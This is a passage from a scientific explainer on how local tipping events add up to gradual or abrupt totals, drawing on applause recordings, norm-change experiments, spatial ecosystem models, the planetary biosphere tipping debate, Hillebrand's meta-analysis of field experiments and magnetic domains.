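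For their third dataset, Michard and Bouchaud obtained unprocessed recordings of applause from 22 performances in one Paris concert studio, before two audiences of about 1,000 people each. They used the time since the clapping began as the driver. Each listener would clap for a certain time if uninfluenced by others, but few people want to be the last one clapping. The 17 usable recordings gave an exponent of 0.64, with an error of 0.07. Some applause took more than ten seconds to fade, while two endings took less than a second, too fast for the recordings to resolve. Michard and Bouchaud interpret these two as true jumps, which they did not find in the birth or phone data. They add that phone companies can sell only a limited number of phones a month, so a jump in demand would look like a fast but finite rise in sales.

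They also tried to test the prediction with crime statistics from American states between 1960 and 2000, but crime rose in much the same way everywhere, so the peaks varied too little. Bouchaud later cited an exponent of 0.55, with an error of 0.16, for soap purchases at a Swiss online supermarket.

All four exponents are closer to 2/3 than to 1, but this is weaker support for imitation than it appears. Michard and Bouchaud first rescaled every curve to the same total change, so curves of the same shape give an exponent of 1 whatever caused them. An exponent below 1 means that narrower peaks contain less of the total change. Strong coupling would have this effect, because the burst near the middle has slower change on either side. But so would a new law or product that caused a short burst during a slow trend.

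Michard and Bouchaud consider this kind of explanation for birth rates. They argue that the arrival of the contraceptive pill cannot explain the whole decline, because the peaks differ so much between countries. Bouchaud adds that if the driver simply moved faster in some countries than in others, the exponent would be 1. Neither argument applies when countries differ in both their slow trends and their sudden shocks.

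Measurement error is another possible cause. Michard and Bouchaud put the typical error in a fitted height or width at 20%. Random errors in the widths pull a fitted exponent towards zero, so a true exponent of 1 could appear lower. The size of this effect depends on how much the populations really differ, which is hard to establish from five countries.

The prediction also holds only near the critical coupling, and nobody measured how close these populations were to it. They may not need to be very close, because *Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* cites simulations in which the avalanches kept much of their characteristic size distribution 40% away from the critical point.

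The abrupt endings are perhaps the best evidence of the three, since independent listeners would be unlikely to stop within the same second. But a shared cue, such as a performer leaving the stage, could have the same effect. Michard and Bouchaud call for a larger set of recordings made under controlled conditions. Bouchaud suggests looking for the avalanches themselves at finer time resolution, since they would be much harder to explain without imitation. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, found that theoretical models greatly outnumbered empirical tests across the field.

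### Experiments on norm change

Experimenters can set the coupling themselves, which removes much of this ambiguity. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members. In each round, the computer paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time, one person after another began to earn more from green, and everyone knew this. But two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever chose the less common colour.

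The students' preferences thus changed gradually, while the penalty coupled their choices. If b is the net benefit of the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, a person who does not expect to influence anyone should switch once a share of

0.5 − 0.5 b/p

of the society has switched. Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold. People who believe that their own example will speed up the change should switch earlier, and these beliefs differ from person to person. In simulations, societies almost always changed if the tipping threshold was below about 35% and rarely did if it was higher.

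| Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|
| 23% (lower penalty) | 5 of 6 |
| 30% (higher benefit) | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Penalty chosen by participants (40% on average) | 1 of 6 |

In the societies that changed, the share choosing green rose to the tipping threshold and then increased rapidly. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same authors, reports that the share never exceeded 20% in societies with a threshold of 43%. Nearly everyone in these societies eventually preferred green, so the share choosing it was a very poor measure of what people wanted.

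The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies. Most of the societies had thresholds of 23%, 30% or 43%, so the results are stronger evidence for a sharp drop somewhere between 30% and 43% than for one at 35%. Every condition included a penalty, so the experiment compares stronger coupling with weaker coupling but has no comparison without coupling.

Andreoni and colleagues tried several ways to help societies with a 43% threshold to change. One was a reward for the four people who had chosen the eventual winning colour for the longest. This produced a group of instigators in every society, but only three of the six societies changed. The reward did not encourage people who were slightly less willing to move, so the instigators had no followers. Much the same gap stopped Granovetter's second riot. An opinion poll led to change in five of six societies, probably because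 it shifted everyone's expectations at once.

The simulations also suggest that societies with more varied beliefs should change at somewhat higher tipping thresholds, just as a wider spread helps a riot to start. The experiment did not test this directly, because Andreoni and colleagues controlled the payoffs but not how much people differed.

Outside the laboratory, researchers would need to know people's thresholds before a change begins. In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) developed a way to estimate them. Participants chose repeatedly between options such as energy policies or messaging apps, with different levels of support shown for each option each time. From these choices the team inferred how much support each person needed before adopting something new.

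*Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (University of Zurich, 2026) found that people's thresholds for change varied widely. In its simulations on real social networks, campaigns that chose their first adopters by both threshold and network position consistently did better than those that used only one. The experiments used simplified signals of support, so it is uncertain whether people would respond as strongly to the behaviour of real friends and colleagues.

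## How does the arrangement of patches in space change the outcome?

In Granovetter's model, each rioter responds to the whole crowd, but in most ecosystems a patch mainly affects the patches next to it, because seeds land close to the parent plant and muddy water drifts into the next bay. The same set of thresholds can therefore make the total change gradually or jump suddenly, depending on which patches are neighbours.

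In *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, Van Nes and Scheffer ran three ecosystem models on a row of patches. Each patch had its own value of an environmental factor such as soil fertility or water level. An overall driver, such as rainfall or nutrient load, slowly changed and then changed back. Without dispersal (the movement of seeds, animals or nutrients between patches), the total across all patches changed gradually, as it did for the hundred imaginary lakes.

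With dispersal, the outcome depended on the layout. When good and poor patches were scattered at random, the row still tended to collapse abruptly, with almost as much hysteresis as a row of identical patches. When conditions changed smoothly along the row, the total changed gradually and showed much less hysteresis. This difference comes from what happens at the boundary between an area that has shifted and one that has not.

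### How a front moves

Mathematicians call such a boundary a front. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021), in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, study fronts by adding space to the kind of model used earlier for a single lake. One simple version is

∂y/∂t = D ∂²y/∂x² + y − y³ + μ + h(x)

Here y is the state of the ecosystem at position x. It is near −1 in the original state and near +1 in the shifted state. The terms on the right do the following:

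- D ∂²y/∂x² is dispersal. It raises y where the neighbours on average have higher values, and lowers it where they have lower ones. A larger D means stronger dispersal.
- y − y³ is the local feedback, which pushes y away from 0 and towards −1 or +1.
- μ is the driver, which is the same everywhere.
- h(x) is the difference between conditions at x and the average. The local driver at x is therefore μ + h(x).

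Without dispersal, a patch shifts when its local driver reaches 0.385 and shifts back when the driver falls to −0.385. Between these values, the patch can stay in either state.

Suppose that conditions are the same everywhere and only the left half of the landscape has shifted, with a front separating it from the rest. Dispersal pulls places near the front towards a middle value, and the local feedback then pushes them into one state or the other. At μ = 0, the Maxwell point, the two states are equally strong, so the front stays where it is. If the driver μ is higher, the shifted state spreads, and if it is lower, the original state spreads back.

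For small μ, the front moves at a speed of about 2.1μ√D, or about 0.21 units of length per unit of time if D is 1 and μ is 0.1. At that speed, a landscape 100 units long with the shifted state at one end takes about 470 time units to change over, and the total rises at a constant rate, although each point changes within about 15 time units as the front passes.

This route to gradual overall change differs from those described so far in that every patch has the same threshold and the driver stays constant. The driver is only about a quarter of the way from the Maxwell point to the threshold, so a patch on its own would not shift.

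In the dryland model in *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (Banerjee, Baudena and colleagues, 2023), evenly spread vegetation survives until a rainfall parameter falls to about 5.8 if spatial effects are left out. But once half of the landscape is bare, the bare soil spreads at any value below about 6.35, a threshold almost 10% higher.

A front starts from an area that has already shifted, such as a burnt or overgrazed one. In *Resilience of Alternative States in Spatially Extended Ecosystems*, van de Leemput, van Nes and Scheffer (2015) therefore define resilience as the size of the area that a strong local disturbance must affect to trigger a shift. In two dimensions, a small round area of the shifted state shrinks even above the Maxwell point, because places along its curved edge have more unshifted neighbours than shifted ones. The smallest area that can grow has a radius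 of roughly D divided by the speed of a straight front. If D is 1, this radius is about 9 units at μ = 0.05 and about 5 at μ = 0.1, so smaller disturbances can trigger a shift as the driver worsens.

### Why random scatter and a smooth gradient differ

A front stops where the local driver crosses the Maxwell point, and physicists then call it pinned. The two layouts that Van Nes and Scheffer compared differ in how often a front meets such a place.

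Suppose first that conditions vary at random from patch to patch, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that dispersal is strong enough for a front to span 40 patches. The front responds to the average of those patches, which has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 because good and poor patches largely cancel out. The landscape therefore behaves almost as if it were uniform, and nothing shifts until the driver is near 0.3. By then, a front would stop only at a group of 40 patches whose average was 0.3 below the mean, which is more than nine standard deviations. There is almost certainly no such group, so the shift spreads from the first area to all the others.

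This explanation holds only if patches are small compared with the dispersal distance. If each patch is much wider than a front, a single robust patch can stop the front.

In a landscape 100 kilometres long, where h falls steadily from +1 at the left end to −1 at the right, the left end shifts first, when μ reaches −0.615 and the local driver there reaches 0.385. The front then runs to the right and stops about 19 kilometres away, where the local driver is zero. After that it advances one kilometre for each increase of 0.02 in μ.

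When the driver falls again, the front retreats along the same path, because the Maxwell point is the same in both directions. The table compares this landscape with and without dispersal. In both cases, the driver first rises until every patch has shifted.

| Driver μ | No dispersal, rising | No dispersal, falling | Dispersal, rising | Dispersal, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
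| −0.5 | 6% | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 31% | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 94% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Hysteresis remains only near the two ends, where the whole landscape is still in one state and no front has formed. Van Nes and Scheffer also found in their models that hysteresis is mostly limited to the phase before any patch has shifted, and that the first patch to shift then causes its neighbours to shift one after another.

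By the time the driver reaches 0.5, dispersal has spread the shift to places that would not have shifted on their own. But it also helps those places recover sooner when the driver falls.

The size of the first jump is 0.385 divided by the total range of conditions, which is 2 here. If conditions across the landscape varied by less than 0.385, the first shift would spread through all of it. A smooth gradient therefore makes the total change gradually only if it covers a wide range of conditions.

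### Partial tipping

Bastiaansen and colleagues call events like the first jump in this example partial tipping, another name for fragmented tipping. The result is a coexistence state, in which a stationary front separates the two states. If conditions rise and fall several times across a landscape, fronts can stop in several places, and the total may climb in a series of steps.

Their largest example is the Earth's climate. Ice reflects sunlight, which keeps the planet cold and so preserves the ice, a positive feedback. A model that treats the planet as a single point has only two stable states, one without ice and one with ice everywhere. When the model includes latitude, the poles receive less sunlight than the equator, and the atmosphere and oceans carry heat between them. A third kind of state then appears, with ice only at the poles. Bastiaansen and colleagues find similar intermediate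 states in simple models of ocean circulation, tropical forest and shallow lakes. Lake Veluwe may have been in such a state while only its shallows were clear.

The two states can also coexist only if the landscape is long enough to fit the front between them. In the equation above, a front is about 3.1√D wide. If D is 0.01, it takes up about a sixth of a landscape 2 units long. If D is 1, the front would be longer than the landscape, so the whole system shifts together. The farther dispersal reaches, the larger a system must be to tip in parts. A large lake can be big enough for this, but a small, well-mixed pond may have to tip as a whole.

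### When noise, weak dispersal or disorder removes the jump

Real populations also fluctuate by chance, because individual plants and animals may or may not die or reproduce in a given year. Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues, in *Eluding catastrophic shifts*, added this demographic noise to a similar equation for population density ρ on a two-dimensional grid:

∂ρ/∂t = aρ − bρ² − cρ³ + D∇²ρ + noise

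The driver is a, the growth rate of a very sparse population, and lower values mean worse conditions. Because b is negative, growth speeds up as the population becomes denser, which is the positive feedback. The term cρ³ stops the population from growing without limit, and D∇²ρ represents dispersal in two dimensions. The variance of the noise is proportional to the density, so an empty area stays empty until individuals arrive from outside.

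With b = −2, c = 1, D = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the population still collapsed abruptly, but both states could last only when a was between about −0.98 and −0.95. Without noise or space, the same values of b and c give two stable states when a is anywhere between −1 and 0.

Villa Martín and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The transition became continuous when they

- raised the noise variance from 1 to 4,
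- cut dispersal from 1 to 0.1, or
- gave each place its own value of b, drawn at random between −2 and 0.

"Continuous" here describes the density the population eventually settles at for each value of a. It does not mean the change is slow.

Strong noise and weak dispersal probably have similar effects because both let small areas die out and recover independently. A larger area then contains a mixture of empty and occupied patches, so its average density can take any value. The team calculated the most likely density at different scales under weak dispersal. For single grid cells it jumped from a high value to zero, but for boxes 64 cells wide it fell to zero continuously. When places differ, the least favourable areas empty first and more resilient ones follow step by step.

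These results depend on the number of dimensions. With noise, an abrupt collapse to zero is impossible in a one-dimensional landscape, such as a river. In three dimensions, random differences between places are not enough to prevent it.

This seems to contradict Van Nes and Scheffer, who found abrupt collapses along a one-dimensional row with random conditions. The most likely explanation is noise, which can clear a small area at any time. Fronts can therefore start long before any patch reaches its threshold, giving each region time to reach whichever state its own conditions favour. Villa Martín and colleagues also studied very large systems over very long periods, with grids of up to about a million cells, so a modest-sized landscape may still shift abruptly if the driver changes quickly.

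When the decline was smoother, the population also died out under milder stress. It originally died out when *a* was near −0.96, but with strong noise it died out at about −0.71, and with weak dispersal at about −0.52. Villa Martín and colleagues suggest that managers could make a transition smoother, for example by burning or watering selected zones or by keeping animals from spreading seeds. They warn that this may make an ecosystem more predictable but also more vulnerable.

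### Patterns that plants create themselves

Vegetation in drylands can create differences between places even where the ground is uniform. In *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation*, Rietkerk, Bastiaansen and colleagues describe how this happens. Rain soaks into soil more easily where plants grow, so a clump of plants helps itself and its closest neighbours. But the clump also draws water from farther away, which leaves less for plants there.

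As the climate gets drier, uniform vegetation breaks up into a regular pattern. First bare gaps appear, then stripes or labyrinths, and finally separate spots of vegetation. Scientists call these Turing patterns, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who first studied the mechanism behind them.

The death of one clump harms the plants right beside it but leaves more water for clumps farther away, so coupling changes sign with distance. Each loss makes some survivors safer, whereas in Granovetter's crowd each new rioter only made others more likely to join.

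At a given level of rainfall, vegetation patterns with many different spacings between patches can be stable. When rainfall declines, a pattern keeps its spacing until that spacing becomes unstable, then shifts to a wider one. Total vegetation therefore falls in several small steps instead of one large collapse, and some plants survive at rainfall levels too low for uniform cover.

Rietkerk and colleagues argue that such patterns can be a sign of resilience, whereas ecologists had treated them as a warning of imminent collapse. Satellite images of dry savannas in Africa support part of this argument. Patterns with different spacings occur close together under similar conditions, and their spacing has stayed the same for decades although conditions changed. This is good evidence that many patterns can be stable under the same conditions, but it does not establish that any of these landscapes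 would have collapsed without its pattern.

Patterns can also slow the spread of bare soil. A front between two uniform states stands still only at the Maxwell point, but a front between patterned vegetation and bare soil can stand still over a range of conditions. In models, a series of droughts may then kill the outermost plants one row at a time, with long pauses in between that make the loss easy to overlook.

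Not every ecosystem can form patterns in this way. Banerjee and colleagues compared their dryland model with a model of the boundary between savanna and tropical forest. Grass fuels fires that kill forest trees, and the trees shade out the grass. Neither type of vegetation draws in needed resources from farther away. In 3,000 simulations with different settings, a patch of savanna inside a forest never settled into a stable pattern.

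But when the growth rate of forest trees varied by only about 5% from place to place, patches of forest and savanna could exist side by side indefinitely. The variation put some places above the Maxwell point and others below it, so the fronts between forest and savanna stopped moving.

If existing differences between places smooth the total, a map of soil or rainfall should show which places will shift first. If the plants organise themselves, such a map may be of little use, and the regular spacing of the clumps is better evidence. Neither mechanism guarantees a gradual decline. Banerjee and colleagues caution that whether patterns prevent a collapse depends on which patterns remain stable, and that researchers must check this case by case.

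### When uneven pressure makes a collapse worse

Differences between places help stop a front only if they stay in the same place. Grazing, for example, is an uneven pressure that moves. Many shrubs in dry regions have thorns or other defences that also protect the plants beside them, so animals do the most damage to plants that stand alone.

In a simulated dryland of 100 by 100 cells, a plant with vegetation on all four sides has a 5% chance of dying each year. The chance for a plant with no neighbours is 15% under light grazing and 45% under heavy grazing. Plants also improve the soil next to them, which helps bare cells recover.

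Under light grazing, vegetation thinned as the environment worsened, and the remaining plants gave way to desert only once they covered 16% of the land. Under heavy grazing, the collapse came when plants still covered 44%. Afterwards the desert was likely to persist even if the environment improved.

Uneven grazing increases the coupling because each plant that dies exposes its neighbours to the animals. In the landscape with a gradient, a front stopped when it reached better ground. Here, grazing is always heaviest at the edge of the surviving vegetation, and that edge moves inwards as plants die. Dense patches are well protected until they begin to break up, so the landscape can look healthy shortly before it collapses.

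But heavier grazing also raises the average pressure, and even models with evenly spread grazing predict that more grazing makes a desert harder to reverse. So the simulation shows that uneven pressure does not always make a decline more gradual, but not how much of the added risk comes from the unevenness.

### Confining a collapse

If a front stops wherever the local driver crosses the Maxwell point, people might be able to stop one by creating such a place. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen (2026), in *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world*, used the equation above to calculate where a limited effort would help most. They measured effort as the change in the local driver, averaged over the landscape.

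In one case, the driver was 0.2 everywhere and a front in the middle of the landscape separated the shifted state from the unshifted one. Without intervention, the shifted state spread across the whole landscape. Lowering the driver to the Maxwell point everywhere would require an intervention of 0.2. A narrow barrier at the front stopped the spread with an intervention of 0.015, less than a tenth as much.

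A budget of 0.035 pushed the front back slightly, but in a landscape with natural variation, the same budget restored the original state everywhere. The intervention only had to move the front into an area that already favoured the original state. The front then retreated without further intervention.

Preventing a shift from starting took a much larger budget. In a landscape where conditions were worst in the middle, the centre normally shifted when the driver reached −0.09. A budget of 0.3 raised that value to 0.63, but required changes across the middle 61% of the landscape. This is a large intervention, since the distance from the Maxwell point to the threshold is only 0.385.

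At a driver of 0.7, the same budget could no longer prevent a shift. The best plan was to give up the centre and place a barrier on either side of it. Some untreated areas beyond the barriers kept their original state because no front reached them.

These calculations assume that managers know the conditions at every point. They also use a one-dimensional landscape, where a front cannot go around a barrier. In a real landscape, a front might go around, and a fire or drought on the far side could start a new front. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen leave two-dimensional patterns and realistic costs to future work.

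The table lists how the total responds in the models described in this section.

| Conditions | Total as the driver worsens | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Patches differ, no dispersal | Gradual | Present throughout |
| Dispersal, small patches scattered at random, little noise | Mostly one jump | Almost as large as for identical patches |
| Dispersal, wide and smooth gradient | Small jump, then gradual | Mainly near the two ends |
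| Dispersal, uniform conditions, a large local disturbance | Gradual spread of a front, even if the driver stands still | Little while both states are present |
| Two dimensions, with strong noise or weak dispersal | Continuous, but the population dies out under milder stress | None |
| Self-organised patterns | Several small steps | Reduced |
| Heavy grazing, worst for isolated plants | Jump from fairly dense cover | Large |

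## Do real ecosystems change gradually overall while their parts collapse?

In the models described so far, a total changes gradually if its parts differ enough and have little influence on one another. Ecologists disagree about how far real ecosystems meet these conditions. They have disagreed most sharply about the living world as a whole.

### The dispute over a planetary tipping point

In *Approaching a state shift in Earth's biosphere* (2012), Barnosky, Hadly and colleagues argued that the global ecosystem can shift in the same way as a single lake. They considered it highly plausible that people would cause such a shift within decades to centuries.

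A year later, Brook, Ellis and colleagues, in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, disagreed. They accept that individual lakes and forests can tip. By a planetary tipping point they mean a jump or a sharp bend in a global total, such as the carbon that all land ecosystems take up. Three conditions make one more likely:

- Ecosystems on different continents respond alike to the same pressure.
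- Strong connections carry a change quickly from one continent to another.
- The pressure is similar everywhere.

In the terms used here, these are a narrow threshold spread, strong coupling and a uniform driver. A narrow spread and a uniform driver could together cause a global jump, and strong enough coupling could cause one on its own.

Brook and colleagues then checked four pressures against these conditions:

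- **Climate change** affects the whole planet, but temperature and rainfall change by different amounts in different regions, and ecosystems vary in how they respond.
- **Land-use change** has mixed effects. Turning forest into pasture is very different from putting livestock on natural grassland, and some conversions even increase the uptake of carbon.
- **Habitat fragmentation** can make a local population collapse, often when 10–30% of the original habitat remains. But the threshold depends on the species and on the surrounding land, and habitat that one species loses may suit another.
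- **Species loss** is lowering the global number of species, but introductions outnumber local losses across about two-thirds of the land.

They concluded that global totals will change fairly steadily, and that a single global figure is a misleading way to describe such varied changes.

Their case is weakest for climate change. They cite models in which the Amazon rainforest could turn into savanna at more than 3–4°C of warming, and estimates of a 3–5°C threshold for the northern conifer forests. These ranges overlap, and both forests are very large. A total can jump even when most of its parts have widely spread thresholds, as in the earlier example of one heavily weighted unit. At 0.2°C per decade, though, warming from 3°C to 5°C would take a century, so yearly figures might still look smooth.

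### A shared driver or a chain reaction?

Barnosky and colleagues based part of their argument on field studies suggesting that an undisturbed patch of landscape can tip once people have disturbed 50–90% of the patches around it. By 2011, people had converted at least 43% of the Earth's land to farms and cities, or about 0.92 hectares per person. If land use per person stayed the same, the converted share would reach 50% at a population of 8.2 billion, which they expected in 2025, and 70% at 11.5 billion, perhaps by 2060. They acknowledged that nobody knows the threshold for the whole planet, and that it may become clear only in retrospect.

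Neighbouring patches in a landscape exchange seeds, animals and water, but few such links connect forests on different continents. Brook and colleagues describe one long-distance link, in which crops in the western United States fed migrating snow geese, whose growing numbers then caused abrupt damage to Arctic ecosystems. The likelihood of a planetary tipping point depends on how many links like this exist and how strong they are.

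The other part of the argument concerns pressures that reach everywhere, such as rising carbon dioxide and more acidic oceans. Carbon dioxide from burning coal is a driver, because it affects every ecosystem whether or not any of them has shifted. Ecosystems are coupled when the collapse of one adds to the pressure on the others, as when a dying forest releases carbon dioxide. Barnosky and colleagues show that the driver is strong. Brook and colleagues reply that the coupling is weak, since changes in vegetation alter atmospheric carbon dioxide much less, and more slowly, than people's emissions do. Both can be right, because even if a strong shared driver causes many local collapses, they will add up to a global jump only if the thresholds are close together or the coupling is strong.

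Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, argue that global tipping points have occurred, though rarely, and that they arose from processes that link the whole planet rather than from weakly connected local ecosystems. They add that evolutionary innovations have also transformed the world, and that theories based only on bifurcations and networks leave these innovations out.

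A later assessment, Global Tipping Points (2023), says that the whole biosphere is unlikely to tip and that local shifts will probably add up to fairly linear global change. It reports field evidence for tipping in local and regional ecosystems such as lakes, coasts and forests, but the evidence for areas approaching the size of a continent comes from models.

### When whole regions shifted together

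The end of the last ice age is the most recent global shift. According to Barnosky and colleagues, glacial conditions lasted about 100,000 years, then gave way to today's warmer climate within about 3,300 years. Most of the biological change took place in 1,600 years, and about half of large mammal species died out.

Barnosky and colleagues consider this transition abrupt because it took only about 3% as long as the state before it. Brook and colleagues focus mainly on decades and centuries, and on that scale it would look gradual. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what period to measure over.

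Brook and colleagues themselves suggest one possible global tipping point. Coral reefs seem to have disappeared suddenly worldwide about 200 million years ago, at the end of the Triassic period. A massive release of carbon dioxide had probably made the oceans warmer and more acidic. The collapse would meet Brook and colleagues' conditions for a global tipping point if reef-building species had similar tolerances, since the changes in the oceans put them all under much the same pressure. But rocks of this age are hard to date precisely, so reefs that seem to have vanished together may have died thousands of years apart.

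All of these past shifts coincided with worldwide changes in the climate, atmosphere or oceans. They show that a whole region, or even the planet, can shift when a strong driver acts everywhere, but not that local collapses can spread around the world without such a driver.

### Thousands of experiments, few visible thresholds

Geological cases also can't show how common thresholds are in today's ecosystems. A team led by the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand looked for thresholds in a much larger set of data by combining 36 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. These covered 4,601 field experiments on pressures such as warming, added nutrients and the loss of species, according to iDiv (2020), a German biodiversity research centre.

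Each experiment compared an ecosystem under pressure with an undisturbed one. The team expressed the response as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, so 0 means no effect and 0.69 means a doubling. They then applied three tests to each meta-analysis.

| Test | What thresholds should produce | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Do responses change as the pressure increases? | A change, but gradual responses also produce one | 23 of 36 |
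| Does the spread of responses change markedly? | A wider spread once some ecosystems have tipped and others have not | 8 of 36 |
| Do the responses form separate clusters? | One cluster for each state | 0 of 36 |

Only three of the eight positive results in the second test fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, warming on corals, and fertiliser on microbial respiration. In three others the spread grew only at the highest pressure, and in the remaining two it shrank.

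When the team pooled all the experiments, the spread grew only in the top 3.5% of the range of pressures. Pressure that strong can transform an ecosystem, so a big response there is no surprise. But even the weakest pressures sometimes changed an ecosystem more than fivefold. Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up.

### Could pooling the studies hide thresholds?

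Each experiment contributed one pressure and one response, so the data do not follow any single ecosystem past its threshold. The pooled data are also an aggregate, so differences between the ecosystems' thresholds can smooth the average response.

The third test partly avoids this problem because it looks for clusters instead of an average. But random variation can hide the clusters. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single hump if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. A threshold that halves the biomass moves the response by 0.69, so the clusters merge if the standard deviation within each is more than about 0.35.

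The real variation may be much larger. If the fivefold responses to weak pressures are the outer edge of a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.8. Crossing a threshold would then have to change an ecosystem about fivefold to produce two visible clusters. This is a rough estimate from the pooled data, and responses within a single meta-analysis may vary less.

Hillebrand's team found the same weakness when they ran the tests on simulated data. With no random variation, the three tests together could identify most kinds of threshold. With moderate variation, the test for clusters failed almost completely, and the test for spread also lost power quickly unless every ecosystem had the same threshold. The result of 0 out of 36 is therefore weak evidence of how many ecosystems have thresholds, and better evidence that managers would struggle to find a threshold in such data.

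The experiments also rarely lasted more than a few tens of generations of the organisms studied. They measured functions such as growth and respiration, but a meadow may grow just as much after most of its species have changed.

In 2021, other ecologists objected that experiments and field studies have documented thresholds in many individual ecosystems, and that pooled data cannot overturn this evidence. They also argued that knowing a threshold may exist can make people more careful, even if nobody knows exactly where it is. In experimental games, players used a shared resource more cautiously when they knew it could collapse.

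Hillebrand's team replied that they had never denied that thresholds exist. But researchers who find no threshold are less likely to publish, so a long list of positive cases does not show how common thresholds are. The players in the games had also been told there was a threshold, which managers of real ecosystems rarely know. The team also noted that limits tend to become targets, as when officials set fishing quotas at or above the maximum that scientists recommend.

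Longer records partly answer the objection about short experiments. *Special feature*, an overview of papers on long-term ecological data, describes multiple past cases in which ecosystems reorganised in response to outside changes. Sediments preserved much of this evidence. The same publication bias could affect these studies, so they too are better evidence that such shifts happen than of how often they do.

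### Comparing the parts with the total

A direct test would follow the same patches for decades and compare each one with the regional average. The average alone is not enough. For example, *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* (Cooper, Willcock and Dearing, 2020) cites an 80% fall in the Caribbean's coral cover between 1977 and 2001, an average loss of 3.3% of the original cover each year. Every reef may have thinned slowly, or a different one in every 24 reefs may have lost 80% of its coral each year while the others stayed the same. Only surveys of individual reefs could show which is closer to the truth.

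Land-use figures cover both local and overall change, but they are less informative than they appear. A plot can change from forest to field within a year, while the total area of converted land grows over centuries. Barnosky and colleagues' method implies that people had converted about 6% of the land in 1800, 10% in 1900, 15% in 1950 and 43% in 2011. But they estimated the earlier figures by multiplying the population by the modern area per person, so the total has to grow as smoothly as the population. Clearing a forest is also different from crossing a threshold, because people remove the trees directly and the forest would not have collapsed otherwise.

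According to Brook and colleagues, perhaps four-fifths of the world's ecosystems have gone through at least one regime shift caused by people. Yet total plant growth on land stayed fairly stable over the half-century before they wrote, and the land's uptake of carbon held steady or rose. This fits the idea that the total changes gradually, but differences in thresholds may not be the reason, since gains in some places can cancel losses in others. The regime shifts also took place over thousands of years, so 50 years of stable growth is too short a record to tell how the total responded to most of them.

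Unlike these global figures, the satellite survey of American lakes by Soranno and colleagues follows each lake separately. Its results suggest that sudden local change is common in lakes, but the evidence that smooth regional averages hide lasting collapses is much weaker than the theoretical case.

### How long does a large ecosystem take to collapse?

Even after a large ecosystem starts to collapse, the change may take decades. Cooper and colleagues compared the size and duration of 42 regime shifts, 25 of them in the sea, 13 in fresh water and 4 on land. On average, the duration T increased with the area A as

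T ∝ A^0.22

An ecosystem ten times as large therefore takes only about 1.7 times as long to shift. For an area the size of the Caribbean reefs, about 20,000 square kilometres, the formula gives a collapse time of 15 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 50 years. For the Amazon, which is about 275 times as large, it gives 49 years, with an interval of 10 to 260 years.

The exponent of 0.22 is low enough to suggest that large ecosystems start to collapse in several places at about the same time. It would be 0.5 if a single front crossed an ecosystem at a constant speed, because the duration would then be proportional to the ecosystem's length, and 1 if equal patches collapsed one after another at a fixed rate.

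Cooper and colleagues suggest two explanations. A shared driver can affect several parts of a large ecosystem at once, and one part can destabilise its neighbours when it fails, as when one bushfire ignites others. In their computer models, ecosystems divided into more separate modules took longer to shift. Better mixing shortened the shift in two models but made no difference in a third.

The estimate was robust to removing single cases or adding large random errors to the data. Removing the Sahara, which influenced the result most, lowered the exponent to 0.19. But area accounts for only about half of the variation in duration (on a logarithmic scale). The comparison also mixes lakes, seas and deserts, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from differences between types of ecosystem. Duration rose more steeply with area in the few cases on land than in the rest.

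More importantly, the data include only ecosystems that did shift, so they can't show how often a large ecosystem avoids a general collapse because only some of its parts collapse. A fast shift can also look gradual. If the Amazon collapsed evenly over 49 years, it would lose about 2% of its original area each year, and an annual survey would show a steady decline.

### What magnets can show

Researchers can't make the Amazon collapse repeatedly, so Dearing, Thompson and colleagues, in *Reconciling global tipping point theories*, compared ecosystems with real magnets, which are easy to test in a laboratory. In these magnets, the driver is the outside magnetic field.

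A magnetic domain is a region in which the atoms' magnetic directions line up. A magnet with a single domain hardly responds to an opposing field until the whole domain suddenly reverses, and restoring it takes a strong field in the other direction. Dearing and colleagues call this a hard response and compare it to how a small, well-mixed lake responds. A magnet with many domains starts to change in a weaker field, as one domain after another realigns, and is easier to restore. They call this a soft response and compare it to how patchy dryland vegetation responds.

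Seen up close, even a soft magnet changes in steps. Defects in the material hold the boundaries between domains in place, much as good patches of ground stop a front in a landscape, until the field is strong enough to free them and they jump forward. This is called the Barkhausen effect, and the jumps are the avalanches that the random-field Ising model describes. Dearing and colleagues illustrate the steps with a magnetisation curve enlarged about 100 million times. When researchers repeated an experiment on the same thin film, the pattern of steps varied, so a predictable total can consist of unpredictable local changes.

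But a soft response isn't always gradual. Some materials with a few large domains switch in a weak field, but almost all at once. As in the earlier examples, the effective number of units matters.

Dearing and colleagues expect large, varied ecosystems to recover fairly easily, by analogy with soft magnets, which have little hysteresis. But having many parts doesn't by itself make recovery easy. The total for the 1,000 independent units described earlier changed smoothly, but it lagged as far behind the driver as each unit did. Another example is the neodymium magnet that Dearing and colleagues use as an illustration. Images show its domains reversing region by region, yet it took an opposing field of 2.6 tesla to reverse half of its magnetisation. Neodymium magnets are permanent magnets, which manufacturers value because they are hard to demagnetise.

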